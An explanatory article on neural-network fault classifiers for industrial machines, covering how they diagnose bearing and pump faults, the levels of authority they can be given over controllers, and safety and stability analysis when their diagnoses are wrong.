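# Neural-network fault classifiers that control industrial machinery, and how to keep them safe

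## From a fault warning to an automatic action

A fault classifier is a neural network that labels a machine's sensor data as "healthy" or as one of several named faults, such as a damaged bearing or a blocked pipe. For most of the technology's history, the label has gone to a maintenance planner, who decides whether someone needs to look at the machine. It can also go straight to the controller, the industrial computer that runs the machine. The controller then slows, stops, switches or retunes the machine without waiting for a person to decide, so a wrong label directly affects how the machine runs.

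### Maintenance by condition

*A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (Jamshidi, Kim and Arif, 2025) puts maintenance at 15 to 60 percent of the cost of goods produced, depending on the industry. The simplest policy is to run a machine until it breaks, which needs almost no planning but can end in a long stoppage or an injury. Servicing machines on a fixed schedule prevents many breakdowns, but fitters then replace parts that could have lasted much longer. In predictive maintenance, sensors record how the machine is running, software looks for signs of wear, and fitters service the machine when the data indicate that it needs work.

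Jamshidi and colleagues divide the software's job into diagnostics, which finds and locates an existing fault, and prognostics, which estimates how long the machine will last. Fault classifiers do diagnostics. Lee, Su and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*, include maintenance among the factory jobs that once relied on manual work and that algorithms can now handle, but they still expect fault diagnosis to provide a timely alert before a failure.

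### From sensor to diagnosis

The chain starts with a sensor signal. *Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification Under Variable Conditions* (2025) lists vibration, motor current, sound and thermal images as common inputs for bearing faults, and plants often record temperature and pressure as well. Vibration signals carry a lot of detail because a damaged bearing knocks slightly each time a ball rolls over the damage. Motor current is easier to access. In *Centrifugal Pump Fault Detection with Convolutional Neural Network Transfer Learning* (2024), Sunal, Velisavljevic and colleagues measured it near the control panels of working pumps in the UK, using sensors that clip around the supply wires. This works even for a submerged sewage pump that technicians cannot reach.

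*Rolling Element Bearing Fault Detection and Diagnosis with One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Network* (Pubalan, Jidin and colleagues, 2026) is a compact example of the rest of the chain. Pubalan and colleagues used public recordings from a laboratory motor at Case Western Reserve University, where researchers had cut small faults into bearings with electric sparks and fitted accelerometers (vibration sensors) that took 48,000 readings a second. They divided the recordings into windows of 500 readings, and the network classifies one window at a time. Each window lasts about 10 milliseconds, less than a third of a turn of the motor shaft. Each starts 300 readings after the previous one, so consecutive windows overlap, and a knock cut off at the end of one may fall wholly within the next.

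The network receives the window as a row of 500 numbers. The first layer slides 64 short templates, each 100 readings long, along the row and records how strongly each template matches at each position. The second layer does the same to the first layer's output with 32 templates of length 50. After each of these layers, the network shrinks the data by keeping only the largest of every four values. An algorithm sets the templates during training, adjusting them over fifty passes through thousands of windows whose true condition the researchers already know.

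A further layer of 100 units combines the matches, and the last layer produces fourteen raw numbers, one for "healthy" and thirteen for bearing faults of different kinds and sizes. A formula called softmax turns the raw numbers into scores. If the raw numbers are z₁ to z₁₄, the score for class k is

exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₄)).

The scores are all positive and add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the diagnosis. Because the scores add up to 1 for any input, the classifier still assigns one of the fourteen classes to a loose sensor cable or a fault that never occurred in the training data, sometimes with a high score.

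Designers choose the window length. A longer window covers more turns of the shaft, and so more knocks, but delays the result. *Fusing Spectral Correlation Density Imaging with Deep Learning for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* (2025) uses windows of 10,000 readings taken at 25,600 a second, so each window lasts about 0.4 seconds. It analyses the frequencies in each window to classify the bearing as healthy or as having an inner-ring or outer-ring fault.

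### The errors

A false alarm is a fault reported on a healthy machine, and a missed fault is a real fault reported as healthy. A wrong diagnosis is a real fault reported as a different fault. Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the classifier's decision that it is present. Delay is easy to overlook because it cannot be measured from a single window. A classifier can label nearly every window correctly and still detect a fault too late to protect the machine.

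Accuracy, the usual headline figure, is the share of windows that the classifier labels correctly. It combines the first three errors and does not measure delay. Combining them hides differences in how classifiers fail. In the tests by Pubalan and colleagues at the heaviest motor load, the classifier labelled every healthy window correctly but scored only 85 to 87 percent on two of the fault classes, so all its mistakes were on faulty bearings. The classifier built by Sunal and colleagues did worse on healthy pumps than on faulty ones, which means false alarms. It also had only two classes, "faulty" and "non-faulty", so it could not confuse one fault with another, but a controller could not use its output to choose the action that suited the fault.

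### A work order or a command

In the usual, open-loop arrangement, when the classifier labels a window "outer-ring fault", a person reads the result. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (Hamilton and Ali, 2026) describes a maintenance programme in five stages: collecting data, computing health indicators from them, detecting faults, predicting the remaining life, and supporting a decision. Even the last stage, called "Decision Support and Action", produces a recommendation that planners fit around cost, spare parts and the production schedule. The result is a work order, such as one to open up the bearing on Thursday.

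Speed hardly matters in this arrangement. Sunal and colleagues' devices measured each pump at most once an hour and sent the readings to a server that generated alarms and fed a dashboard.

In a closed loop the classifier's output changes the machine's operation without a person acting first, and so changes the data that the classifier receives next. The controller gets "outer-ring fault" and carries out whatever its program attaches to that label, perhaps a lower speed. (Most machines contain ordinary feedback already, such as the circuit that holds a motor at its set speed. That alone does not put a classifier in the loop.)

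The two uses tend to sit in different parts of a plant's computer system. In their joint guidance on AI in industrial control, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the national cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, place predictive maintenance at the site-wide level, where software analyzes stored data from the whole plant. They place classification for local control on the small controllers beside the machine, some of which already run light, pre-trained models to spot anomalies or maintain a known safe state. A classifier can have several degrees of authority between displaying a message and full control, but the big step is letting it act without human approval.

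Moving from a warning to an automatic action makes three differences. First, no person filters out the errors. A planner who gets an odd alarm can look at last week's readings, or remember that a fitter changed the seal yesterday, and dismiss it. The false alarm has then taken up some of the planner's time. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an AI assistant that proposes alarms to a human user and is instructed to treat a false alarm as worse than a missed fault, because the user does a follow-up analysis in vain. That ranking may suit an assistant, but it is hard to defend once the output goes to a controller, where a false alarm can stop production and a missed fault can leave a failing machine running at full load. People are an imperfect filter, though. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that alarm errors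 distract operators and can lead them to make errors of their own.

Automatic action also leaves people less time to catch errors. A controller can carry out a wrong command before anyone has finished reading the message about it, whereas a wrong work order can wait until someone questions it. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest passing the recommendations of "more passive" AI systems through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. They urge caution with systems that directly influence control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

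The action also changes the data the classifier receives next. Slowing a pump changes its vibration, current and temperature, whether or not the diagnosis was right. The next window then comes from a machine in a different condition, which may be rare in the training data.

Control engineers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks were involved. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), a study of fault detectors on a helicopter under automatic control, starts from the observation that feedback generally weakens the effect of a fault and so makes it harder to detect. For example, a controller that corrects a drift also removes the evidence of it. The mathematical analysis in *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) shows that the control input can raise the threshold that a fault's effect must exceed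 to be detected, and that it also changes the size of that effect. Both works study detectors that compare a machine with a mathematical model of it, so they do not measure the problem for neural classifiers. But a neural classifier has to work from the same data, which the controller's corrections have changed.

### What safety engineers mean

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* describes it as a state in which most of the causes of an accident are already present and only one or two more are needed. Excess pressure in a closed vessel is a hazard, even if the vessel never bursts.

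A safety function is meant to bring a machine into a safe state, or keep it there, when a given hazard arises. A machine is in a safe state when that hazard is absent or acceptably small. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), publisher of the field's basic standard, IEC 61508, gives the example of a valve that should open in 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, so that the vessel does not rupture. The legal definition in the European Union's Machinery Regulation includes the condition that a safety function's failure could increase the risk. A classifier that can fail without making anyone less safe therefore performs no safety function, even if it saves money.

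Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. It includes a pressure sensor and a valve, which have to respond to conditions in the plant, but not a thick vessel wall, which makes the plant safer without having to respond to anything.

Plants with serious hazards usually also have a protection system, separate from the normal controls, that trips the machine (stops it automatically, to protect people or equipment) when a measurement passes a limit. TÜV NORD's *Functional Safety*, a certification body's introduction to the subject, describes such independent systems as long-standing practice in process plants. According to the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, a typical protection system reaches a safe state by cutting the power to a motor or opening a valve to relieve pressure. The system has some probability of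 failing when it is needed.

The safety integrity level, or SIL, sets how small that probability must be. It grades how reliably a safety function must work, from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. IEC states explicitly that the SIL is a property of the function, so in the vessel example it covers the sensor, the logic and the valve together. Asking for the SIL of a neural network alone therefore makes little sense, and it is more useful for an engineer to ask whether the network is part of a function that has one.

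### An invented pump

In a hypothetical plant, a cooling-water pump supplies equipment that cannot run without flow, and a standby pump is available. A fault classifier monitors the running pump. The possible actions are to warn the operator, slow the pump, switch to the standby, or stop.

| The invented pump | Value |
|---|---|
| Time the standby needs to reach full flow | 20 seconds |
| Time between the classifier's decisions | 10 seconds (8,640 windows a day) |
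| Faults that need action | 1 a year |
| Time from the start of that fault to damage | 120 seconds (12 windows) |
| False-alarm probability, per window on a healthy pump | 0.001 |
| Detection probability, per window during the fault | 0.95 |

The argument for letting the classifier act automatically is that a dangerous fault causes harm 120 seconds after it starts if no person or system intervenes. Engineers call this interval the process safety time. An operator who needs two minutes to notice a message, check the readings and decide what to do has used all of it. Hourly measurements, which are frequent enough for a slowly wearing bearing, would most likely miss the whole event.

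The controller does not have the full 120 seconds either. The standby needs 20 seconds, so the controller must send the command to switch within 100 seconds of the start of the fault, and it can use only the first ten of the twelve windows. With a detection probability of 0.95, the first window will usually be enough.

False alarms are the argument against letting the classifier switch pumps automatically. It decides 8,640 times a day, and the pump is healthy on almost all of those occasions, so a false-alarm probability of 0.001 produces about 8.6 false alarms a day, or some 3,150 a year, against one real fault. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones in this way. A planner who received eight or nine false warnings a day would probably stop reading them, and a controller programmed to switch pumps at every fault report would make that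 many unnecessary switches.

Stopping only the invented pump would be unsafe, because the equipment it cools would lose its flow. The safe state is either continued flow or a shutdown of that equipment together with the pump, whereas a machine whose hazard is a moving blade is normally safe at standstill. A wrong diagnosis can cause similar harm. If the classifier labels a failing bearing as a blockage, and the controller responds to a blockage by slowing the pump, the equipment gets less water, the standby stays off, and the 120 seconds continue to elapse.

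## Deciding what the classifier may do to the machine

If the controller on the hypothetical pump only warns the operator, a false alarm leads to a glance at a screen, but if it stops the pump, the plant loses its cooling. Engineers therefore have to decide what the classifier may do before they can say how accurate it needs to be. The classifier's authority level is how far it may act by itself, from showing a message to changing the controller.

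### Seven levels of authority

| Level | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed fault | Undoing the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display a message | Some of the operator's attention | Small, if people still check the machine | Dismiss the message |
| Raise a work order | A fitter's visit, perhaps a good part thrown away | The fault grows until the next inspection | Cancel the order before the fitter opens the machine |
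| Hold the next job | Idle time | The next part or batch goes onto a faulty machine | Release the hold |
| Reduce speed or load | Lost output, or too little flow | The faulty machine runs at full load | Restore the speed |
| Switch to a standby | Wear from an extra start, and trouble if the standby is faulty too | The running machine fails while the standby sits idle | Switch back, which means another start |
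| Stop | A halted process and perhaps scrapped work | The machine runs on to damage | Restart, which takes seconds on some machines and days on others |
| Retune the controller | A healthy machine runs on settings meant for a faulty one | The controller keeps settings that no longer suit the machine | Restore the old settings, once someone notices |

At the first two levels, nothing happens to the machine until a person acts. The third closes the loop, because the classifier's label holds the next job without a person acting. The harm an action can do depends on the machine, so it does not rise steadily down the table. Stopping a drill between two parts loses a few minutes, whereas slowing the invented pump can leave the equipment it cools short of water. Retuning comes last because it is harder to notice than a stop. A machine with altered settings can look normal until the next disturbance,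 when it responds differently.

The level determines how rare false alarms must be. The invented pump's classifier makes about 3.15 million decisions a year, each with a false-alarm probability of 0.001. Suppose the controller acts on single windows. If the plant accepts one unnecessary switch a month, the probability has to fall to about 0.000004, some 260 times lower. If the action is a stop, and the plant accepts one unnecessary stop in ten years, the probability has to be about 30,000 times lower than 0.001.

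The harm from a missed fault depends largely on whether anyone else is checking the machine. While a fitter still walks past the pump every morning, missing a slow fault does little harm, because the fitter is likely to notice it. If the plant cancels those rounds because it now relies on the classifier, the same miss can destroy the pump.

Undoing a command also does not always undo its effects. An operator can restart a stopped furnace line within minutes and still have to scrap everything that was inside it.

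A plant can set a different level for each of a classifier's labels, so that "failing bearing" switches the pumps while "blockage" only displays a message. This helps when the classifier recognises some faults much better than others, or when the wrong action for one fault would be especially harmful.

Research on digital twins, which are computer models of particular machines or processes kept up to date with sensor data, makes a coarser distinction. *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes prescriptive twins, which produce ranked recommendations, from autonomous twins, which carry out control actions in real time with minimal human supervision. The boundary falls between the work order and the hold, so five very different actions share the label "autonomous". The paper adds that a less autonomous twin may already provide substantial value, depending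 on the goal.

### Where classifiers act today

Machine tools are a clear example of an automatic stop in production. When a drill or milling cutter breaks, a computer-controlled machine can keep running and spoil the part. *Tool Breakage Detection using Deep Learning (2018)* attributes large losses to breaks that people don't find in time. According to the IIoT World trade article *How to Reduce Tool Failure with CNC Tool Breakage Detection*, a breakage alarm may stop the machining cycle so that operators can replace the tool. A stop suits this fault because a false alarm requires a short check, while a missed break can ruin the workpiece.

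But the article covers breakage detection in general, and many such detectors need no neural network. Qian, Ma and colleagues judged that most tool-monitoring methods worked only in the laboratory and that few were stable enough to sell. One obstacle was having to fit extra sensors to the tool or the workpiece. Their own detector, built for a batch production line, used the sensors already inside the machine.

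A plant might reduce a machine's speed automatically because doing so can treat a fault as well as limit the damage, as it does in steel casting. In continuous casting, molten steel passes through a cooled mould and leaves it as a strand with a solid shell around a liquid core. If the shell tears, liquid steel escapes into the plant, an accident called a breakout. *Breakout prediction for continuous casting by fuzzy mealy automata* explains that slowing the cast keeps a weak spot in the mould for longer, so that it can cool and heal over.

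SNN, a Dutch neural-network research group, describes a network designed to detect the temperature pattern of a tearing shell. Its training data came from 262 castings, in which a conventional alarm system had raised 86 real alarms and 171 false ones, so about two in three were false. A plant may accept that ratio when an alarm only slows the cast and a breakout means a long shutdown, but it would be hard to accept if every alarm ended the cast. At least one breakout system in a working steel plant can lower the casting speed by itself, though it uses logical rules instead of a neural network.

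Other industries also use automatic holds and load reductions. Chip factories use software called fault detection and classification, which compares a tool's sensor readings with limits and can hold the next batch of wafers. Wind-turbine controllers can lower the power when a component runs too hot. A fixed limit on a measurement can trigger either action, so neither practice shows by itself that a neural classifier controls the machine.

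Research on nuclear reactors has gone furthest in working out what a system should do after a diagnosis. In *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) tested such a system, NAMAC, on a simulator of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor. One neural network uses sodium temperatures at three places to estimate the highest temperature inside the fuel, which no sensor measures directly. This network isn't a fault classifier, because it estimates a number instead of naming a fault. The software then lists possible actions, and a second network predicts the peak temperature after each one. NAMAC recommends the action that leaves the largest margin below the safety limit of 685 °C.

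In the main test, one pump slowed to half speed over 50 seconds. Ten seconds into the fault, NAMAC recommended running the other pump at its maximum, 150 percent of normal speed. With that action, the fuel peaked at 655.5 °C, below the forecast of 664.1 °C. With no action, it passed the limit and reached 698.8 °C, 53.5 seconds after the fault began. Lin and colleagues paused the simulated reactor while NAMAC calculated, so the test does not show whether the advice would arrive in time on a real reactor.

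In tests on pump failures outside the training data, NAMAC classed a significant share of unsafe outcomes as safe when the pump slowed faster than in any training example. An operator who reads a wrong recommendation has at least a chance to reject it, and the full design also checks the reactor's response against the forecast.

So NAMAC is at the display level, despite its name. *Development of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control (NAMAC) System*, the project's final report, also describes a system intended to give recommendations to operators.

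A real reactor has since come under automatic remote control. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a demonstration at PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. A team in Idaho moved an auxiliary control rod to even out small changes in power, first through an ordinary digital control loop and later with a model trained by trial and reward. No one on site moved the rods by hand. The reactor's own safety systems could still override the commands, and the model adjusted power but did not diagnose faults. The demonstration is evidence that a learned model can command real equipment within narrow limits, but not that a fault classifier can.

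*Fault-Tolerant Closed-Loop Controller Using Online Fault Detection by Neural Networks* (Alanis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier simulation with fault classifiers in the control loop of an induction motor, a type widely used in industry. The motor's controller relies on two current sensors and one position sensor. For each sensor, a small neural network uses the last ten readings to label the sensor healthy or failed. The controller uses the live reading until the label changes to "failed", then holds the last value from before the fault. Another network learns the motor's behaviour as it runs, and the controller calculates its commands from that learned model. This system belongs near the bottom of the table because a label changes which sensor values the controller uses.

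Alanis and colleagues made the three simulated sensors fail in turn, at 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The first failure disturbed the motor briefly, the second less, and the third hardly at all. The better of their two classifier designs, a convolutional network with sliding templates like the bearing classifier's, reached 96 to 99 percent accuracy and caught 98 to 99 percent of the faulty readings.

The classifier's precision, the share of its fault reports that are correct, was only 79 to 92 percent. Between 8 and 21 of every 100 fault reports were about a healthy sensor, and each would make the controller ignore a good reading and use an old one. The test also had three sensor failures in seven seconds, far more than a real motor suffers. If faults were rarer and the error rates stayed the same, a larger share of the reports would be false.

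The paper also gives a response time of about 1.7 nanoseconds, which is hard to believe because one layer of the network alone, with 180 units feeding 100, needs 18,000 multiplications. The network's speed on a plant's own controller is still unknown.

There is little public evidence of a neural fault classifier with full authority over a production machine, at least in machining, steel casting and reactor control. The systems used in production take simple, well-understood actions and often use other kinds of detector, while the more ambitious designs come from simulators. Lee and colleagues describe the same gap across manufacturing, where models that do well in the laboratory run into problems in production with system integration, real-time demands and use across several factories. Companies have little reason to publish their control logic, though, so some plants may have gone further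 than the literature shows.

### Official advice on active control

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is directly relevant to choosing the classifier's level of control. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Agencies from seven countries wrote this voluntary guidance and published it on 3 December 2025.

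The agencies arrange uses of AI by the Purdue model, a widely used map of a plant's control layers:

| Control layer | What sits there | The guidance's examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or to spot large deviations |
| 1 | Controllers beside the machine | Light, pre-trained models for local anomalies, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
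| 2 | Supervision of one line or process | Spotting early signs of trouble and alerting operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and supporting operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improving workflows and analysing exported plant data |

Layers 2 and 3 correspond roughly to messages and work orders. A classifier that acts within seconds usually belongs at layer 1, close to the machine. The list includes both established and potential uses, so being listed does not prove that a use is safe.

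CISA and its partners are more cautious about letting AI actively control equipment. They advise operators to limit this when no human is in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI system. Where AI changes the control logic itself, the last level in the authority table, they recommend using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to determine when a person steps in. They also recommend having a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

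The agencies are stricter about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Because these models can produce plausible but false information, the agencies conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The guidance places them mainly on business networks. Some researchers expect them to have a larger role. *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) connects the most autonomous stage of digital twins with language models and software agents. A fault classifier like the one in the pump example does not generate text, so the agencies' objection to language models does not apply to it directly. It is still subject to their broader warning that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently.

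In one cautious example from the guidance, a maintenance system has read-only access to plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service. A separate statistical method checks its predictions for outliers, operators see its performance on their usual screens, and a log records its inputs and outputs. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system without giving it standing access to the plant.

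Read-only access is a stronger limit than a restriction written into the classifier's program. If a classifier can write to the controller but its program only displays messages, one software change could move it to a higher level. A classifier with read-only access has no connection for sending commands, so someone must install one first, which gives the plant a chance to review the decision.

### When waiting for a person costs more

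Some faults develop too quickly for anyone to approve an action. The hypothetical pump allowed only 120 seconds, and the simulated reactor passed its temperature limit in less than a minute. In such cases, a warning is mostly useful as a record of what went wrong.

CISA and its partners cite slow AI systems as a reason to limit active control, since a late command can be as bad as none. But slow human response is the reason to automate, so designers have to compare the two delays for the particular machine. A small neural network on a controller beside the pump may produce a result well within ten seconds, while using a model in a distant data centre adds the delay of the network connection.

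The case for automatic action is stronger at unstaffed sites, such as a remote pumping station where a technician can take hours to respond to a message. Lin and colleagues intend NAMAC to advise operators, but they mention small reactors operating remotely as a possible exception, where such a system might replace the traditional control guidelines. A reactor on a spacecraft near Mars would be an extreme example, since a radio signal from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to arrive. But an unstaffed site also has nobody to notice a wrong action, so a mistaken stop at the pumping station could last all night. The case for automatic action at these sites is strongest when the action is easy to reverse and feedback from the machine shows whether it worked.

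CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI may also lose manual skills and miss safety-related information when the AI misses it. A plant that automates the fast response still has to train people to take over when the automation fails.

The automatic device doesn't have to be a neural network. A simple switch that detects low flow can start a standby pump, and the agencies advise operators to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before using AI. A classifier is worth using if it detects a failing bearing while the flow is still normal, early enough for the standby pump to take over without interrupting the flow. If it detects the fault only after the flow has dropped, the switch does the same job and has fewer ways to fail.

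### Four questions about each action

Even when a classifier diagnoses a fault correctly, the action that follows can cause harm. For example, promptly stopping a faulty cooling unit while its standby is dismantled in the workshop leaves the equipment without cooling. An analysis limited to which components might break can miss this, because every component still in service has worked as designed.

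System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding such cases. Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure: who or what can give commands, and what information comes back. For each command they ask in what circumstances it would be dangerous if the command

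- is missing when the machine needs it;
- comes when the machine does not need it;
- comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- ends too soon, or goes on too long.

The last step is to look for causes, such as a wrong label, an old sensor reading or a controller program that does not fit the situation. For the invented pump, the main hazard is loss of flow to the equipment, and damage to the pump is a further loss. The answers for two commands follow.

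| Question | Switch to the standby | Stop the running pump |
|---|---|---|
| What if the action is missing? | The pump fails after 120 seconds and the equipment loses its flow | The failing pump runs on to damage, though flow continues if the standby is already running |
| What if the controller wrongly gives it? | A healthy pump hands over for no reason, and flow stops if the standby does not start | The equipment loses its flow, unless the standby is already running |
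| What if it is mistimed? | After 100 seconds, the standby reaches full flow too late | Before the standby reaches full flow, the equipment can be short of water for up to 20 seconds |
| What if it ends too soon? | The controller cancels the start, and the standby never reaches full flow | The pump restarts with the fault still present |

These answers lead to rules for the controller. It should start the standby first and stop the running pump only when a flow measurement confirms that the standby has taken over. If the standby is out of service, the controller should refuse an automatic stop and call the operator at once. (Whether the classifier then counts as a safety component is a separate legal question.)

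If the classifier correctly labels the first window after the fault starts, the controller can send the switch command at 10 seconds. The standby reaches full flow at 30 seconds, and the controller can then stop the failing pump with 90 seconds to spare. Under the same rules, a false alarm causes an unnecessary start and some wear, but no loss of flow as long as the standby works.

STPA does not show how often any of these cases will occur. The classifier's 8.6 false alarms a day would still wear out both pumps, however carefully the controller sequences its commands. The method also depends on analysts who know the plant well enough to consider that the standby pump might be on the workshop bench.

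The fourth question raises a problem specific to classifiers. Once the controller has stopped the pump, the vibration disappears, and a classifier that has to choose one of its labels may well choose "healthy". If the controller restarted the pump in response, it would put a damaged pump back into service. A "healthy" label should therefore never be enough to cancel a stop, and the pump should stay off until someone has inspected it.

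## Tracing what a wrong diagnosis does in the control loop

At retuning, the last level in the authority table, the diagnosis selects the rule the controller uses to run the machine. Whether the machine stays steady then depends on the diagnosis as well as on the machine.

### When a diagnosis selects the controller

Fault-tolerant control keeps a machine running acceptably after a component fails. Zakeri and Antsaklis (2019), in *A Data-driven Adaptive Controller Reconfiguration for Fault Mitigation*, distinguish passive and active approaches. A passive design uses one fixed controller to handle every fault the designers expected. It needs no diagnosis, but because it must also handle those faults, it usually runs the healthy machine less well than a controller made for it. An active design changes the controller when a fault occurs. Typically, software diagnoses the fault and then loads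 settings prepared for it.

Researchers have often studied diagnosis and reconfiguration separately. *Threshold Selection Based on Closed-loop Performance for Fault Detection Schemes* (Aberkane and Kinnaert, 2008) notes that work on choosing the new controller typically assumes a perfect diagnosis, with no delay, false alarms or missed faults. Work on diagnosis measures delays and false alarms, but not how the machine behaves after the switch to a new controller. A fault classifier's accuracy on recorded data doesn't measure that behavior either.

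### A loop with one variable

An invented loop small enough to calculate by hand shows how the two halves interact. Let x be the machine's deviation from its target, for example in degrees. At each step the controller measures x and gives a command u, and the machine responds according to

next x = 1.2x + bu.

With no command, the deviation grows by 20 percent a step. The strength of the actuator, the valve or motor that carries out the command, is b. It equals 1 when the actuator is healthy and 0.3 after a fault that removes 70 percent of the actuator's effect. The normal controller uses u = −0.9x. The fault controller uses u = −3x, a command over three times as large for the same deviation, to make up for the weak actuator.

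Putting each command into the equation gives a factor that multiplies x at every step. The loop is stable if that factor lies between −1 and 1.

| Actual state | Diagnosis | Factor per step | What happens to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 | Shrinks quickly |
| Faulty | Healthy (missed fault) | 1.2 − 0.27 = 0.93 | Shrinks slowly |
| Faulty | Faulty | 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 | Shrinks quickly |
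| Healthy | Faulty (false alarm) | 1.2 − 3 = −1.8 | Overshoots the target, by more each time |

Only the false alarm makes the loop unstable. The temperature swings back and forth between too hot and too cold, and after five steps the deviation is about 19 times larger, so a machine that was 1 degree off is about 19 degrees off. If the diagnosis then returns to "healthy", the normal controller needs three steps to bring the deviation below its original size, provided nothing has broken.

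With the missed fault, the deviation takes about ten steps to halve, and a constant disturbance pushes the machine ten times as far from its target as it would with a healthy actuator. The false alarm is not always the worse error. If the deviation grew by 30 percent a step instead of 20, the missed fault would give a factor of 1.03, and both errors would destabilise the loop, though the missed fault would do so much more slowly.

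Designers can reduce the danger by choosing a gentler fault controller. With u = −2.1x, the factor is 0.57 on the faulty machine and −0.9 on the healthy one, so a false alarm causes a long oscillation that eventually dies out. Designers could also drop the diagnosis and use a passive controller, u = −1.85x, which gives a factor of about 0.65 in size in either state. In this loop, then, a correct diagnosis improves the factor from 0.65 to 0.3, but relying on the diagnosis risks a factor of −1.8 when it is wrong. For many machines, the improvement would not justify that risk.

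### Two random processes

Engineers have modeled this problem mathematically for decades. *Detection delays, false alarm rates and the reconfiguration of control systems* (Mariton, 1989) examined how slow and false diagnoses affect a system that changes its own controller. In 1993, Srichander and Walker published the model that later researchers adopted. *Active Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (Mahmoud, Jiang and Zhang, 2003) is a book on the theory.

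The model contains two processes that jump at random. One is the machine's true fault state and the other is the state that the diagnosis reports. *Design of Stochastic Fault Tolerant Control for H2 Performance* gives the reason for the second process: the controller has no direct access to the true state, so it has to follow the reported one. In a short time Δt, the report changes from state i to state j with probability

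q × Δt,

where the rate q depends on i, on j and on the true state. With one possible fault, the report therefore has four rates. While the machine is healthy, one rate governs the start of false alarms and another governs recovery from them. While the machine is faulty, one governs detection and another the loss of a correct diagnosis. Each rate also fixes an average waiting time. A detection rate of 0.1 per second, for example, means an average detection delay of 10 seconds.

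The design is difficult, as *Multiobjective Output Feedback Control of a Class of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Aberkane, Ponsart and Sauter, 2007) points out, because two true states and two reports make four combinations, but there are only two controllers, one for each report. The controller for "faulty" must therefore suit both a faulty machine and a healthy machine with a false alarm. Several earlier methods avoided this problem by assuming that the controller also has access to the true state, which the paper describes as too restrictive for practical use.

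The main result of the theory is a test for what engineers call exponential stability in the mean square. Take the squared deviation and average it over every possible history of faults and reports. The loop passes if this average stays below a curve that decays exponentially:

average of |x(t)|² ≤ a |x(0)|² exp(−ct), for some positive a and c.

To check this, the analyst looks for four positive weights, one for each combination, that make the weighted squared deviation fall on average in every combination, counting the chance of a jump to another. If the machine has several variables, each weight is a matrix. Aberkane and colleagues state that such weights exist if and only if the loop is stable in this sense. The loop can pass even if one combination is unstable, as long as the report changes soon enough to end that combination.

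Actuators have physical limits, which complicate the test. A valve, for example, can't open further than fully open. *Stability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems Driven by Actuators with Saturation* (Mahmoud, Jiang and Zhang, 2002) extends the theory to cover such limits. Its numerical example passed the test when the actuator had no limits and when the command exceeded the limits only mildly, but failed when the analysis allowed the command to exceed them by any amount, however large. The paper calls this last case unstable, but the test can prove only stability, so failing it doesn't show that the system is unstable.

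In the one-variable loop, limiting the command to 1 unit in either direction keeps x from growing forever during a false alarm that starts from a small deviation. Instead, x swings irregularly within 0.6 of the target, and the actuator repeatedly hits its limits. But the limit also means the controller can bring the machine back only from deviations below 5 when the actuator is healthy, and below 1.5 when it is faulty.

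### Why long bursts matter most

Suppose that the machine is healthy and that a false alarm strikes independently at each step with probability p. The squared deviation is multiplied by 1.8² = 3.24 on a step with a false alarm and by 0.3² = 0.09 on any other step. On average it shrinks if

3.24p + 0.09(1 − p) < 1,

that is, if p is below about 0.29. More than a quarter of all diagnoses could be false alarms, and the mean square would still stay bounded.

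In practice, false alarms are seldom independent. A loose cable spoils one window after another, and overlapping windows share some of their readings. Suppose instead that a false alarm, once it has begun, continues into the next step with probability r. Each extra step multiplies the squared deviation by 3.24. If 3.24r is greater than 1 (r above about 0.31), longer bursts contribute more to the average despite being rarer, and the mean square grows without limit, however rarely false alarms begin. By this measure, a classifier with one false alarm a year that lasts two steps on average is worse than one that is wrong on a quarter of all steps, each independently.

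Mean-square stability is a strict standard, because a few enormous deviations can dominate the average. In almost every run, the deviation still dies out if fewer than about two-thirds of the steps are false alarms, and a real machine would trip or hit an actuator limit long before its deviation became enormous. Engineers need to record how long false alarms last as well as the false-alarm rate, because the rate alone doesn't determine whether the loop is safe.

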